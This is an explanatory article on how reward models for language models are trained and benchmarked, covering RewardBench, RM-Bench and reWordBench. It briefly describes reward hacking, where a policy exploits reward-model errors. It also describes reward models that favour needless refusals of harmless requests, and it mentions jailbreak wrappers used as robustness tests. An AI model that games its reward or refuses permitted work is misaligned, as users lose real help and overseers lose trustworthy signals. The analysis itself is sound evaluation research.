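# Evaluating reward models for language models: benchmarks, run-to-run variance and small score differences

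## What a reward model does and how a benchmark scores it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score meant to reflect the answer's quality. Developers of language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these scores during training, when an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. After training, they can also use the scores to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. The reward model stands in for people, who cannot grade every answer a language model produces.

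A reward model makes mistakes, and training a language model against it tends to exploit them. The language model may end up producing answers that score well but that people dislike, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers therefore have good reason to test a reward model before they use it, and since 2024 they have had public benchmarks for doing so. Each benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with answers whose relative quality has already been decided. Scores are percentages, and competing reward models often score close together. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists the top performers on its benchmark, and the models in places eight to fifteen span only 1.4 points. Anyone choosing among those eight needs to know whether they would rank in the same order if they were measured again.

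Training against an automatic score is older than chatbots. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces it to work on translation, captioning and summarization in the 2010s. Researchers trained systems to score well on formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words that a generated text shares with a reference text. The systems learned to produce clumsy text with high word overlap. A few years later, researchers began using scores learned from human preferences for text generation.

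### Two uses: RLHF and best-of-N sampling

Reward models in their present form come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI used them to fine-tune its GPT-3 language model, which means continuing its training on a small specialised dataset, in this case about 13,000 prompts. Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their preferences. Finally, without further human labels, the language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and the reinforcement-learning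 algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

The language model in that last step is the policy. Its training objective has two parts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer from the policy π, and r is the reward model's score, averaged over many prompts and answers. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, the model before this step, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because a policy that drifts too far produces answers unlike those on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model but does not correct its errors.

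Best-of-N sampling is much simpler. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The policy's weights stay the same. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that the method tends to beat RLHF when the outputs have to stay close to the original policy's, but that it requires generating N answers for every reply.

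Best-of-N sampling only needs the reward model to give the right answer the highest score, by any margin. In RLHF the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter, because PPO weighs them against the KL penalty. A benchmark that checks only the order of the scores therefore resembles best-of-N sampling more closely than it resembles RLHF.

### From two scores to a probability

Labellers mostly supply comparisons, and training has to turn those into scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden strength and makes the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depend on the two strengths:

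P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is about 82%. Equal scores would give 50%.

For training, each pair consists of a chosen answer, which the labeller preferred, and a rejected one. The loss for the pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

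loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss in the example is 0.20 if the labeller chose A. If the labeller chose B, the same scores would give a loss of 1.70, and training would raise B's score and lower A's. The margin is the difference inside the brackets, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and it remains in use largely because it worked in the early systems.

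A ranking of more than two answers can be split into pairs. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs, but these share one prompt and nine texts, so they carry much less information than 36 comparisons on separate prompts. When OpenAI's InstructGPT team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (it fitted its training data too closely) after one pass through the data. The team solved the problem by keeping every pair from a prompt in the same training batch.

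Now add 100 to both scores in the example. They become 102.0 and 100.5, the difference is still 1.5, and the probability is still 82%. In general,

(r(A) + C) − (r(B) + C) = r(A) − r(B)

and the constant C may be a different number for each prompt, since the loss never compares answers across prompts. Rafailov and colleagues state two consequences. Reward models that differ only by such a constant predict the same preferences, and they also lead to the same optimal policy in RLHF. The second follows because the constant raises the reward for every possible answer to a prompt equally, which leaves the policy nothing to gain by changing its answers.

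Training therefore does not fix the level of the scores. One reward model may give an answer 2.0 and another may give it 102.0 even though the two rank every pair of answers to a prompt the same way, so raw scores from two reward models are not comparable, and a higher average score does not mean a reward model is better. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models, for example by taking the median of their scores, but found that the median is meaningless if each model adds its own constant to the scores for each prompt. They added a small term to the loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. Malik and colleagues converted each model's scores into ranks within a prompt before comparing reward models on the same set of answers. OpenAI shifted its InstructGPT scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero, which fixes the overall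 level but not the level on each prompt.

Adding the same constant to every score leaves margins unchanged, but margins still depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling all of a reward model's scores would raise the margin in the example from 1.5 to 3.0 and the predicted preference from 82% to 95%, without changing the order of any pair. A large margin may therefore reflect the model's confidence rather than its accuracy in ranking responses.

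### Classifiers, DPO models and generative judges

The reward models on public benchmarks come in three main designs. The standard one is a classifier that outputs a single number, called a scalar. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers usually build one. They take a language model and add a small linear layer that converts the model's internal representation at the end of the answer into a score. They then train the whole model with the Bradley-Terry loss, commonly for a single pass through the data. The model scores each answer separately, with its prompt, so comparing two answers requires running the model twice.

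Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected answers, and a score for any answer then falls out of the policy's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The fraction compares the answer's probability under the trained policy with its probability under the reference model, where training started. Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, which is infeasible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Like the constant C above, it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, leaving the log-ratio. Suppose answer A's log-probability rises from −42 under the reference model to −40 under the trained policy, while answer B's falls from −34 to −35. The log-ratios are +2 and −1, so A scores higher, even though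 B is more probable under both models. DPO's implicit reward measures how preference training changed an answer's probability, so computing it requires both models. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), who introduced the benchmark RewardBench in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, could score DPO models only where the reference model was available.

A generative judge is a language model that compares or rates answers by writing text. It can rate one answer on a fixed scale such as 1 to 10, pick the better of two, or rank a whole list (*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, 2026). A well-known prompt for chatbot evaluation, which Lambert reprints, asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. Early judges were ordinary language models given a prompt like this. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), developers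 later fine-tuned models for the task and more recently began using reinforcement learning. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant version, in which the judge writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise.

Judges have problems that classifiers lack. The verdict on a pair can depend on which answer comes first, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, has its generative judges assess every pair in both orders and averages the results. Ratings are coarse, and Malik and colleagues found that judges often give several answers to a prompt the same rating. Pairwise judging also slows training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training a policy took roughly six times as long with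 a pairwise judge as with a judge that rates answers singly. Because a judge generates its text by random sampling, a second run can return a different verdict. Lambert mentions the common remedy of setting the sampling temperature, which controls that randomness, to zero.

Sources disagree on whether generative reward models are worth the extra effort. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* says they are more accurate than scalar ones, whereas Lambert's textbook says they score lower than existing reward models on the benchmarks.

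### Accuracy, and what can move it

All three designs can take the same test, because a benchmark only checks which answer scores highest. Lambert and colleagues report accuracy as the percentage of prompts where the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. With two answers per prompt, random scoring gets 50%. In most of Malik and colleagues' test, each prompt has one chosen answer and three rejected ones, and the chosen answer must beat all three. Random scoring ranks each of the four answers first equally often, so it gets 25%. This is higher than the 12.5% expected from three independent coin tosses, because one high score for the chosen answer can win all three comparisons. The lower chance score leaves more room between guessing and a perfect score, which helps on subjects where even good reward models do badly.

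A toy test of five items, with invented scores, shows how the two versions work. The two-answer version uses only the chosen answer and the first rejected one.

| Item | Chosen | Rejected 1 | Rejected 2 | Rejected 3 | Two answers | Four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.5 | right | right |
| 2 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 9.5 | 10.1 | right | right |
| 3 | −2.0 | −4.5 | −1.1 | −3.0 | right | wrong |
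| 4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.1 | right | right |

On the same prompts, the same reward model's accuracy is 80% with two answers and 60% with four. The difference comes from item 3, where the chosen answer easily beats the first rejected answer but loses to the second. Scores on item 2 are far higher than those on item 3, but this doesn't affect accuracy because answers are compared only within a row. Items 1 and 2 count equally, although the chosen answer beats the first rejected answer by 2.7 on item 1 and only 0.2 on item 2, so a small change in the scores could flip item 2 but not item 1. Generative judges that give ratings also need a rule for ties. Malik and colleagues give half a point when the right answer ties for first with one other, a third when it ties with two, and a quarter when all four tie.

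Accuracy also depends on how reliable the labels are. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed only about 73% of the time, and Lambert and colleagues estimated that such disagreement limits accuracy on older preference test sets to 60 to 70%. For RewardBench, they instead looked for pairs with a checkable reason to prefer one answer, such as a bug or a false statement in the other, so that a good reward model should be right every time.

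On a 1,000-item test, a lead of one percentage point is a net difference of ten items. Three kinds of variation can produce or erase a lead that small, even when the models don't differ in quality. Item-sampling error arises because a benchmark contains a limited set of questions, and an equally good set would have given a somewhat different score. Inference noise is the change in a fixed model's score between runs of the same test, including runs with different batch sizes, software or sampling. Training-run variance is the spread in scores between reward models trained with the same recipe but different seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the initial weights and data order.

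Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides noise slightly differently, into "data noise" from the choice of questions and "prediction noise", which covers everything from random sampling of answers to training seeds. For reward models, it helps to separate inference noise from training noise, because a downloaded model can vary in how it runs, but retraining from the same recipe may produce a different model.

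## RewardBench: the first public test on chat, safety and reasoning

Before 2024, developers usually tested a reward model on preference data kept out of its training. They took comparisons from an existing dataset, such as Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness or OpenAI's pairs of summaries, and counted how often the reward model agreed with the labeller. Disagreement among labellers limits the score a model can get on such a test. If 70% of people would prefer the same answer in every pair, and the dataset records one person's choice, a reward model that always picks the more popular answer will match the dataset only 70% of the time. Lambert and colleagues estimated the limit at 60 to 70%, so a model that scores 66% might be mediocre or nearly as good as the labels allow.

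That limit is rough, and a few reward models beat it. In Lambert and colleagues' results, the highest score on Anthropic's helpfulness test is 75.7%, from a small model apparently trained on Anthropic's own data, judging by its name. On the new benchmark, the same model scored 35.1% on safety and 32.8% on reasoning, both well below guessing, so agreement with one group of labellers was evidently a poor guide to performance in those areas. Newer training datasets such as UltraFeedback and Nectar had no public test set.

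### How the items were made

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, released RewardBench on 20 March 2024 with a public leaderboard. Ai2's launch announcement, *RewardBench* (2024), covered more than 30 reward models. The core test has 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Most prompts come from existing tests: AlpacaEval and MT Bench for general chat, LLMBar for trick questions that fool AI judges, XSTest and Do Not Answer for safety, and HumanEvalPack for programming.

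| Section | Subset | Items | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (358) | AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model |
| | AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B, similar average length |
| | AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Davinci003, an older OpenAI model |
| | MT Bench Easy | 28 | GPT-4 rating of 10 | GPT-4 rating of 1 |
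| | MT Bench Medium | 40 | GPT-4 rating of 9 | GPT-4 rating of 2 to 5 |
| Chat Hard (456) | MT Bench Hard | 37 | GPT-4 rating of 7 or 8 | GPT-4 rating of 5 or 6 |
| | LLMBar Natural | 100 | Better of two ordinary answers | Worse of the two |
| | LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | Follows the prompt | Follows a closely related prompt |
| | LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | Follows the prompt | Follows a similar prompt written by GPT-4 |
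| | LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | Follows the prompt | GPT-4's deliberately unhelpful answer |
| | LLMBar Manual | 46 | Follows the prompt | Hand-picked trick answer |
| Safety (740) | Refusals Dangerous, Refusals Offensive | 100 each | GPT-3.5's refusal | Harmful text from an uncensored Mistral 7B |
| | XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | Refusal | Compliance |
| | XSTest Should Respond | 250 | Compliance with a harmless request | Refusal |
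| | Do Not Answer | 136 | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
| Reasoning (1,431) | PRM Math | 447 | Reference solution | Wrong solution from a fine-tuned GPT-4 |
| | HumanEvalPack | 984 | Working code | Code with a bug |

The team checked pairs by hand and threw out about 10% of the MT Bench answers. They dropped an AlpacaEval Easy question about what "mcma", an add-on for an old file-sharing program, stood for, because both answers were made up. They told checkers not to skip an item just because the choice was hard, since that would have made the test artificially easy. The ideal of a checkable reason for every label fits the coding items well but MT Bench Hard less so, because the pairs there differed mostly in style, such as length. The team kept those ratings as long as there was some reason for them.

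Answer length is a weakness in the Chat section. According to the leaderboard's notes on Hugging Face, whose averages include the prompt, the chosen side in AlpacaEval Easy averages 2,283 characters and the rejected side 646. AlpacaEval Hard has a similar gap. These two subsets hold 195 of the 358 Chat items, and their chosen answers are about three times as long as the rejected ones, although Lambert and colleagues write that they designed the chosen answers to be of similar length or shorter. In Chat Hard, the rejected answers are mostly longer. In LLMBar Neighbor, for example, the chosen side averages 287 characters and the rejected side 712. A reward model that simply favoured long answers would do well on much of Chat and badly on much of Chat Hard.

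### From subsets to one number

Within each of the Chat, Chat Hard and Safety sections, every item is meant to carry the same weight. According to the code's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, this avoids giving too much credit to small subsets such as MT Bench's. In Reasoning, maths and code each count for half of the score, although there are more than twice as many coding items as maths items.

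The older preference data form a fifth section, Prior Sets. It contains 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, 221 from a smaller Anthropic set, 1,741 from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and 9,000 from OpenAI's summaries. These sizes are so uneven that the team took a plain average of the four scores. An early results table counted all five sections equally. The developers later halved the weight of Prior Sets, because anyone could raise that score by training on the public training data that went with it. The formula became

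score = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior Sets) / 4.5

ArmoRM, a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 8B, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2, 97.3 and 74.3 on the five sections. Its weighted average is 89.0, which is the weighted sum of 400.35 divided by 4.5.

Small differences in the final score can depend on how it is calculated. ArmoRM scores 89.0 with Prior Sets and 90.8 without, and both figures are cited. The paper's own ranking mixes the two formulas. It lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has no Prior Sets result, at 88.1, 0.9 points behind ArmoRM, but the gap is 2.7 points on the four sections that both models completed. Giving maths and code equal weight also affects the final score. GPT-4 Turbo got 67.3% on maths and about 98% on code, for a Reasoning score of 82.7. Counting every item equally would have raised that to 88.5 and added 1.3 points to its final score.

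The weights also make some items count far more than others. Changing the results on about 16 Chat items moves the final score by one point, whereas the same shift takes about 89 coding items. Lambert and colleagues gave no error bars. They expected running the test to add little variability, and much less than training does.

### First results

Starling-RM-34B led the first ranking with a score of 81.5. In the June 2024 revision of the paper, ArmoRM led with 89.0, and Starling scored 81.4 under the new formula.

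Chat was almost solved from the start, which left little room to tell good reward models apart. The conference version of *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists twenty of the top open models, and eighteen of them score above 91 on Chat. The best, FsfairX, scores 99.4, which is two mistakes in 358 items.

Scores were lower on Chat Hard. The best open reward model, ArmoRM, scored 76.8, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, reached 80.6. Starling-RM-34B was right on 91.0% of LLMBar's natural pairs but on only 31.3% of the Neighbor pairs, so about two times in three it gave the higher score to an answer to the wrong question. The imbalance in answer lengths may explain part of this. These reward models may also have learned what a good answer looks like without learning to check it against the prompt.

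Scores varied most on reasoning. Lambert and colleagues describe a smooth range from 35% to 97%, and a few models in their full results fall slightly lower. A score of 35% is well below chance, probably because of the maths items. One older OpenAssistant reward model got only 4.3% of these right, which means it consistently preferred the wrong solutions. Another OpenAssistant model, with only 1.4 billion parameters, got 95.1%, while GPT-4o got 72.5%. The small model is unlikely to be better at mathematics than GPT-4o, particularly as it scored only 49 to 68% on code. The chosen solutions are reference answers and the rejected ones come from a language model, so they differ in format as well as correctness, and a reward model can get nearly everything right or wrong by reacting to format alone. Lambert and colleagues mention the risk of such spurious cues in the reasoning data.

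Models trained with DPO also scored higher on the new tests than on the old ones. Tülu 2 DPO 70B, a chat model, scored 97.5 on Chat and 83.9 on Safety but 52.8 on Prior Sets, barely above chance. Other DPO models showed a similar gap, and Lambert and colleagues did not determine why.

### Three safety patterns behind one average

A reward model can fail on safety by scoring harmful answers above refusals, or by scoring refusals above helpful answers to harmless questions. The Should Respond subset tests for the second failure with prompts that sound dangerous but are not, such as a question about violence in a fictional story. Based on the subset scores, the first two models here are balanced, the next two favour refusal almost regardless of the request, and the last two favour compliance.

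| Reward model | Dangerous | Offensive | Should Refuse | Should Respond | Do Not Answer | Safety, published | Safety, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 79.4 | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.0 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 93.6 | 61.8 | 88.2 | 87.7 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 93.0 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 56.8 | 78.7 | 82.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 41.6 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 71.2 |
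| UltraRM-13B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 66.2 | 94.8 | 37.5 | 54.3 | 58.0 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 25.0 | 61.0 | 51.3 | 92.4 | 25.7 | 52.9 | 58.2 |

Qwen's published average is 76.3, but the model scored an unwarranted refusal above compliance on 146 of the 250 harmless prompts. A policy trained on those scores would probably learn to refuse ordinary users. UltraRM averages 54.3, with 18% on one subset and 94.8% on another, whereas guessing would give about 50% on every subset. It has a strong bias toward compliance, whatever the request. The two models need opposite corrections, which the averages don't show.

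The last column corrects an error in the weights. The published averages match the subset scores only if Should Refuse has 250 items and Should Respond has 154, as the Hugging Face notes list them. The paper gives the reverse, and the scores support the paper, because ArmoRM's 87.2% on Should Respond is 218 out of 250 and no whole number out of 154 gives that figure. The error raises the scores of models that favour refusal and lowers the scores of models that favour compliance. If the harmless answers in Do Not Answer count as refusals, a model that always preferred refusal would get 79% under the published weights and 66% under the correct ones. The correction also cuts Qwen1.5-14B-Chat's overall lead over Zephyr-7B-Gemma from 3.4 points to 1.1.

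### How the benchmark wore out

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported a score of 93.8 for a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 27B, which put it first on the leaderboard in October 2024. That average leaves out Prior Sets, so it should be compared with ArmoRM's 90.8, not the 89.0 ArmoRM gets when Prior Sets is included. The gain over ArmoRM came from Chat Hard, where the score rose from 76.8 to 91.4, while scores on the other three sections fell slightly. The two models are not independent, because ArmoRM supplied the labels for nearly three quarters of the roughly 82,000 pairs in the Skywork training data.

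With top scores already close to the maximum, researchers began to draw conclusions from small differences. Liu and colleagues trained the 27B model with eight different loss functions and concluded that the standard Bradley-Terry loss was best. It scored 93.8, and the next four scored 93.7, 93.6, 93.4 and 93.3. Getting two more Chat items right would raise a model's score by more than the gap between first and second, and the comparison gives only one score for each loss. These results are decent evidence that the alternatives bring no large gain, but not that Bradley-Terry is better than them.

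Further filtering of the training data raised the 27B model's score to 96.8. Liu and colleagues held that version back for more testing, partly because they could not tell whether the score reflected a better reward model or overfitting to the benchmark.

Around the same time, the RewardBench team warned Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the test. The suspect prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset whose makers gave Llama 3.1 405B only the opening of a conversation and let it write the user's question. The RewardBench team suspected that the test prompts were in Llama's training data and that the model was reproducing them. Liu and colleagues then ran the team's script, which looks for matching runs of roughly seven or more words, on their own data and on two other popular datasets.

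| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned | 460 | 445 |

Overlap was therefore widespread, and the cleaned Skywork data still had some. It is much less clear whether the overlap raised scores. When Liu and colleagues retrained on the cleaned data, scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8B model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27B model, although one would expect them to fall if the overlap had helped. Removing every matching pair gave almost the same results. Liu and colleagues suspected that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's, but ordinary variation between training runs could also account for gains of about half a point. Preference 700K had the most overlap, yet the Llama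 3.1 8B model trained on it reached only 86.9. A matching prompt is also a weaker form of leakage than a matching pair, because the training data may contain quite different answers to that prompt.

A benchmark can lose its value without leaked prompts if developers keep choosing data and settings that raise their scores. Malik and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared RewardBench with RewardBench 2, their successor to it. Scores on the two benchmarks were closely correlated among reward models they had trained themselves without tuning them to either test. The correlation was weaker among outside models, which they took as a possible sign of "metric capture" by version 1. This evidence is suggestive at best, because their own models shared a training setup, which alone could have strengthened the correlation. Leading models also scored 20 or more points lower on the new test, but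 much of that drop must come from its harder format, which uses three rejected answers instead of one.

The two Skywork 27B models rank in opposite orders on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The one trained on cleaned data scores higher on RewardBench, 94.3 to 93.8, but lower on RewardBench 2, 75.3 to 75.8.

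## RM-Bench, reWordBench and RewardMATH: do high scores survive a change of style or harder wrong answers?

By late 2024 the best reward models scored above 90 on RewardBench. Those scores might have reflected how well the models could tell better answers from worse ones, or quirks of the test, such as the long chosen answers in its Chat section. Three later benchmarks help distinguish these explanations. RM-Bench varies the length and formatting of answers, reWordBench alters the text in ways that should not affect which answer is better, and RewardMATH replaces the solutions in RewardBench's maths pairs.

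A lower score on such a test has two possible causes. The developers may have overfitted to RewardBench, in which case scores would also fall on new items similar to RewardBench's. Or the reward model may have a weakness that RewardBench could not detect and that overfitting to it did not cause.

Two papers give reason to suspect that reward models favor surface features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, notes that users tend to prefer long answers and that reward models can learn this bias. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

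### RM-Bench: each answer in three styles

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o for nearly all the answers in *RM-BENCH*, so that neither answer in a pair came from an obviously weaker model. For chat, GPT-4o answered factual questions and then inserted an error into each answer, following 23 worked examples. Human annotators checked that the original was correct and that the altered version contained an error. For maths and code, the team sampled several GPT-4o answers to each prompt and kept one right and one wrong, judged by known solutions and unit tests. They dropped any prompt that produced only right answers or only wrong ones, which removed the easiest prompts. For safety, GPT-4o with an over-cautious system prompt supplied needless refusals, and an uncensored Llama model supplied harmful answers.

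GPT-4o normally writes detailed answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. The team had it remove the Markdown to make a plain detailed version, then summarize that version to make a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three chosen and three rejected answers, giving nine comparisons.

One prompt asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. In the right answer, the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and in the wrong one, it illustrates entanglement. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a one-sentence right answer 4.48 and the same sentence with the wrong term 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. The grid below uses that longer sentence as the detailed wrong answer. The other three scores are invented and marked with asterisks.

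| | Rejected, concise (4.47) | Rejected, detailed (4.66) | Rejected, Markdown (4.90*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, concise (4.48) | win (normal) | loss (hard) | loss (hard) |
| Chosen, detailed (4.70*) | win (easy) | win (normal) | loss (hard) |
| Chosen, Markdown (4.85*) | win (easy) | win (easy) | loss (normal) |

Normal accuracy covers the diagonal cells, where both answers have the same style, and is two out of three here. Easy accuracy covers the cells where the chosen answer has the more elaborate style, and is three out of three. Hard accuracy covers the cells where the rejected answer has the more elaborate style, and is zero out of three. The average over all nine cells is 56%.

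A reward model that scored answers only on style would get 100% on easy comparisons, 0% on hard ones and about 50% on normal ones, for an average of 50%. One that ignored style would get about the same accuracy on all three. The gap between easy and hard accuracy therefore shows how much style affects the model's scores. Normal accuracy is the best guide to how well the model judges content, though the two answers in a normal comparison are not perfectly matched in style. In chat, the detailed wrong answers are about 15% longer than the detailed right ones.

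The Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 92.5 on RewardBench, had the highest average in the RM-Bench paper.

| Domain | Items | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 183 | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 69.5 |
| Maths | 529 | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 60.6 |
| Code | 228 | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 54.5 |
| Safety | 441 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| All four | 1,381 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

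(The paper gives the number of chat items as both 183 and 129, but the published percentages only fit 183.)

The hard score of 46.6 is an average of 93.4 on safety and about 31 on chat, maths and code, so it doesn't reflect random guessing. In those three domains, the model scored the wrong answer higher more than two-thirds of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style. Safety is different because one answer refuses and the other complies, which is easy to see in any style. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that a model can make subtler safety judgements. The safety test can still reveal a strong bias toward refusal. StableLM 2 12B Chat, which also leaned toward refusal on RewardBench, scored 99.1 on harmful requests and 38.2 on harmless ones with style matched.

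Style alone can't explain the code results, because the Skywork model scored only 56.9 even when both answers had the same style. No model in the paper scored above 60.5. A newer version of the Skywork model picks the working code in 93% of RewardBench's Python pairs, but RM-Bench's errors can be much harder to spot. In one example, the function must round to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding, which rounds 14.5 to 14, and the longer versions of that answer include the false claim that Python rounds halves away from zero. A reader would have to know how Python rounds halves, or run the code, to catch the error. Some newer judges run code or look up facts before deciding. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges of this general kind on three benchmarks and found uneven gains.

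### Close averages, different habits

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, Anthropic data | 69.2 | 61.4 | 49.7 | 60.1 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, Chatbot Arena data | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

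The top two models are 0.1 points apart on average but 6.4 points apart on hard comparisons, so the breakdown is much more useful than the ranking for choosing between them. A high score on hard comparisons can also reflect a bias toward plainer answers. SOLAR shows this bias, scoring higher on hard comparisons than on easy ones (60.0 and 44.5 on maths).

The two Tülu classifiers help show where the bias comes from, because they share a training recipe but were trained on different sets of 60,000 comparisons. The one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, judges responses almost entirely by style, while the one trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data is much less swayed by it. Their developers built them to compare datasets rather than to top a leaderboard, so overfitting to RewardBench is unlikely to explain the bias. It seems to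 be a real weakness learned from preference data, and it would often have earned credit in RewardBench's Chat section.

Whether it counts as an error depends on what the reward model is for. A visitor who doesn't know superposition from entanglement may well prefer the longer answer, and a model trained to predict that visitor's vote will be right to score it higher. The styles also differ most in chat, where the right answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the concise version and 423 in the Markdown version. Some people would reasonably choose a full answer with one mistake over a single correct sentence. This objection is weaker for maths and code. Better headings don't make wrong code useful, and the Markdown version of a code answer is only about a third longer than the concise one.

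Liu, Yao and colleagues also compared Tülu classifiers with DPO models trained on the same four datasets. When the reference model was available, the DPO models scored higher in all four cases, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. Four results in the same direction are more convincing than any one of those gaps, but the DPO models didn't do better on every kind of comparison. On the Nectar dataset, the DPO model's hard accuracy was 25.4, against 45.4 for the classifier.

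RM-Bench tests only two style features, length and Markdown. The team noticed that one Tülu model strongly preferred code with no explanation, a preference the benchmark does not measure. The scores date from 2024, so they describe that generation of reward models.

### reWordBench: 28 changes that should not matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the text of RewardBench's items in 28 ways, none of which should change which answer is better.

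Nine of them use fixed templates. Seven of these add quotation marks, put spaces around punctuation, append a random Twitter handle or link, append filler such as "and true is true", or encode the prompt in a simple letter-shifting cipher. The other two insert the chosen answer before or after the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. Ten more imitate ordinary noise, including paraphrases, typos, a missing word, machine translation into Spanish and back, and letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets. The last nine target particular subjects. Four alter Python code, one alters the format of maths answers, and four wrap unsafe requests in jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into complying.

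The team tested seven classifiers and three generative judges that ranked near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three of these ten models before and after some of the changes. The Skywork 8B model is the version trained on cleaned data.

| Change | Skywork 8B classifier | InternLM2 20B classifier | Skywork Critic 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
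| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 | 93 → 92 |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
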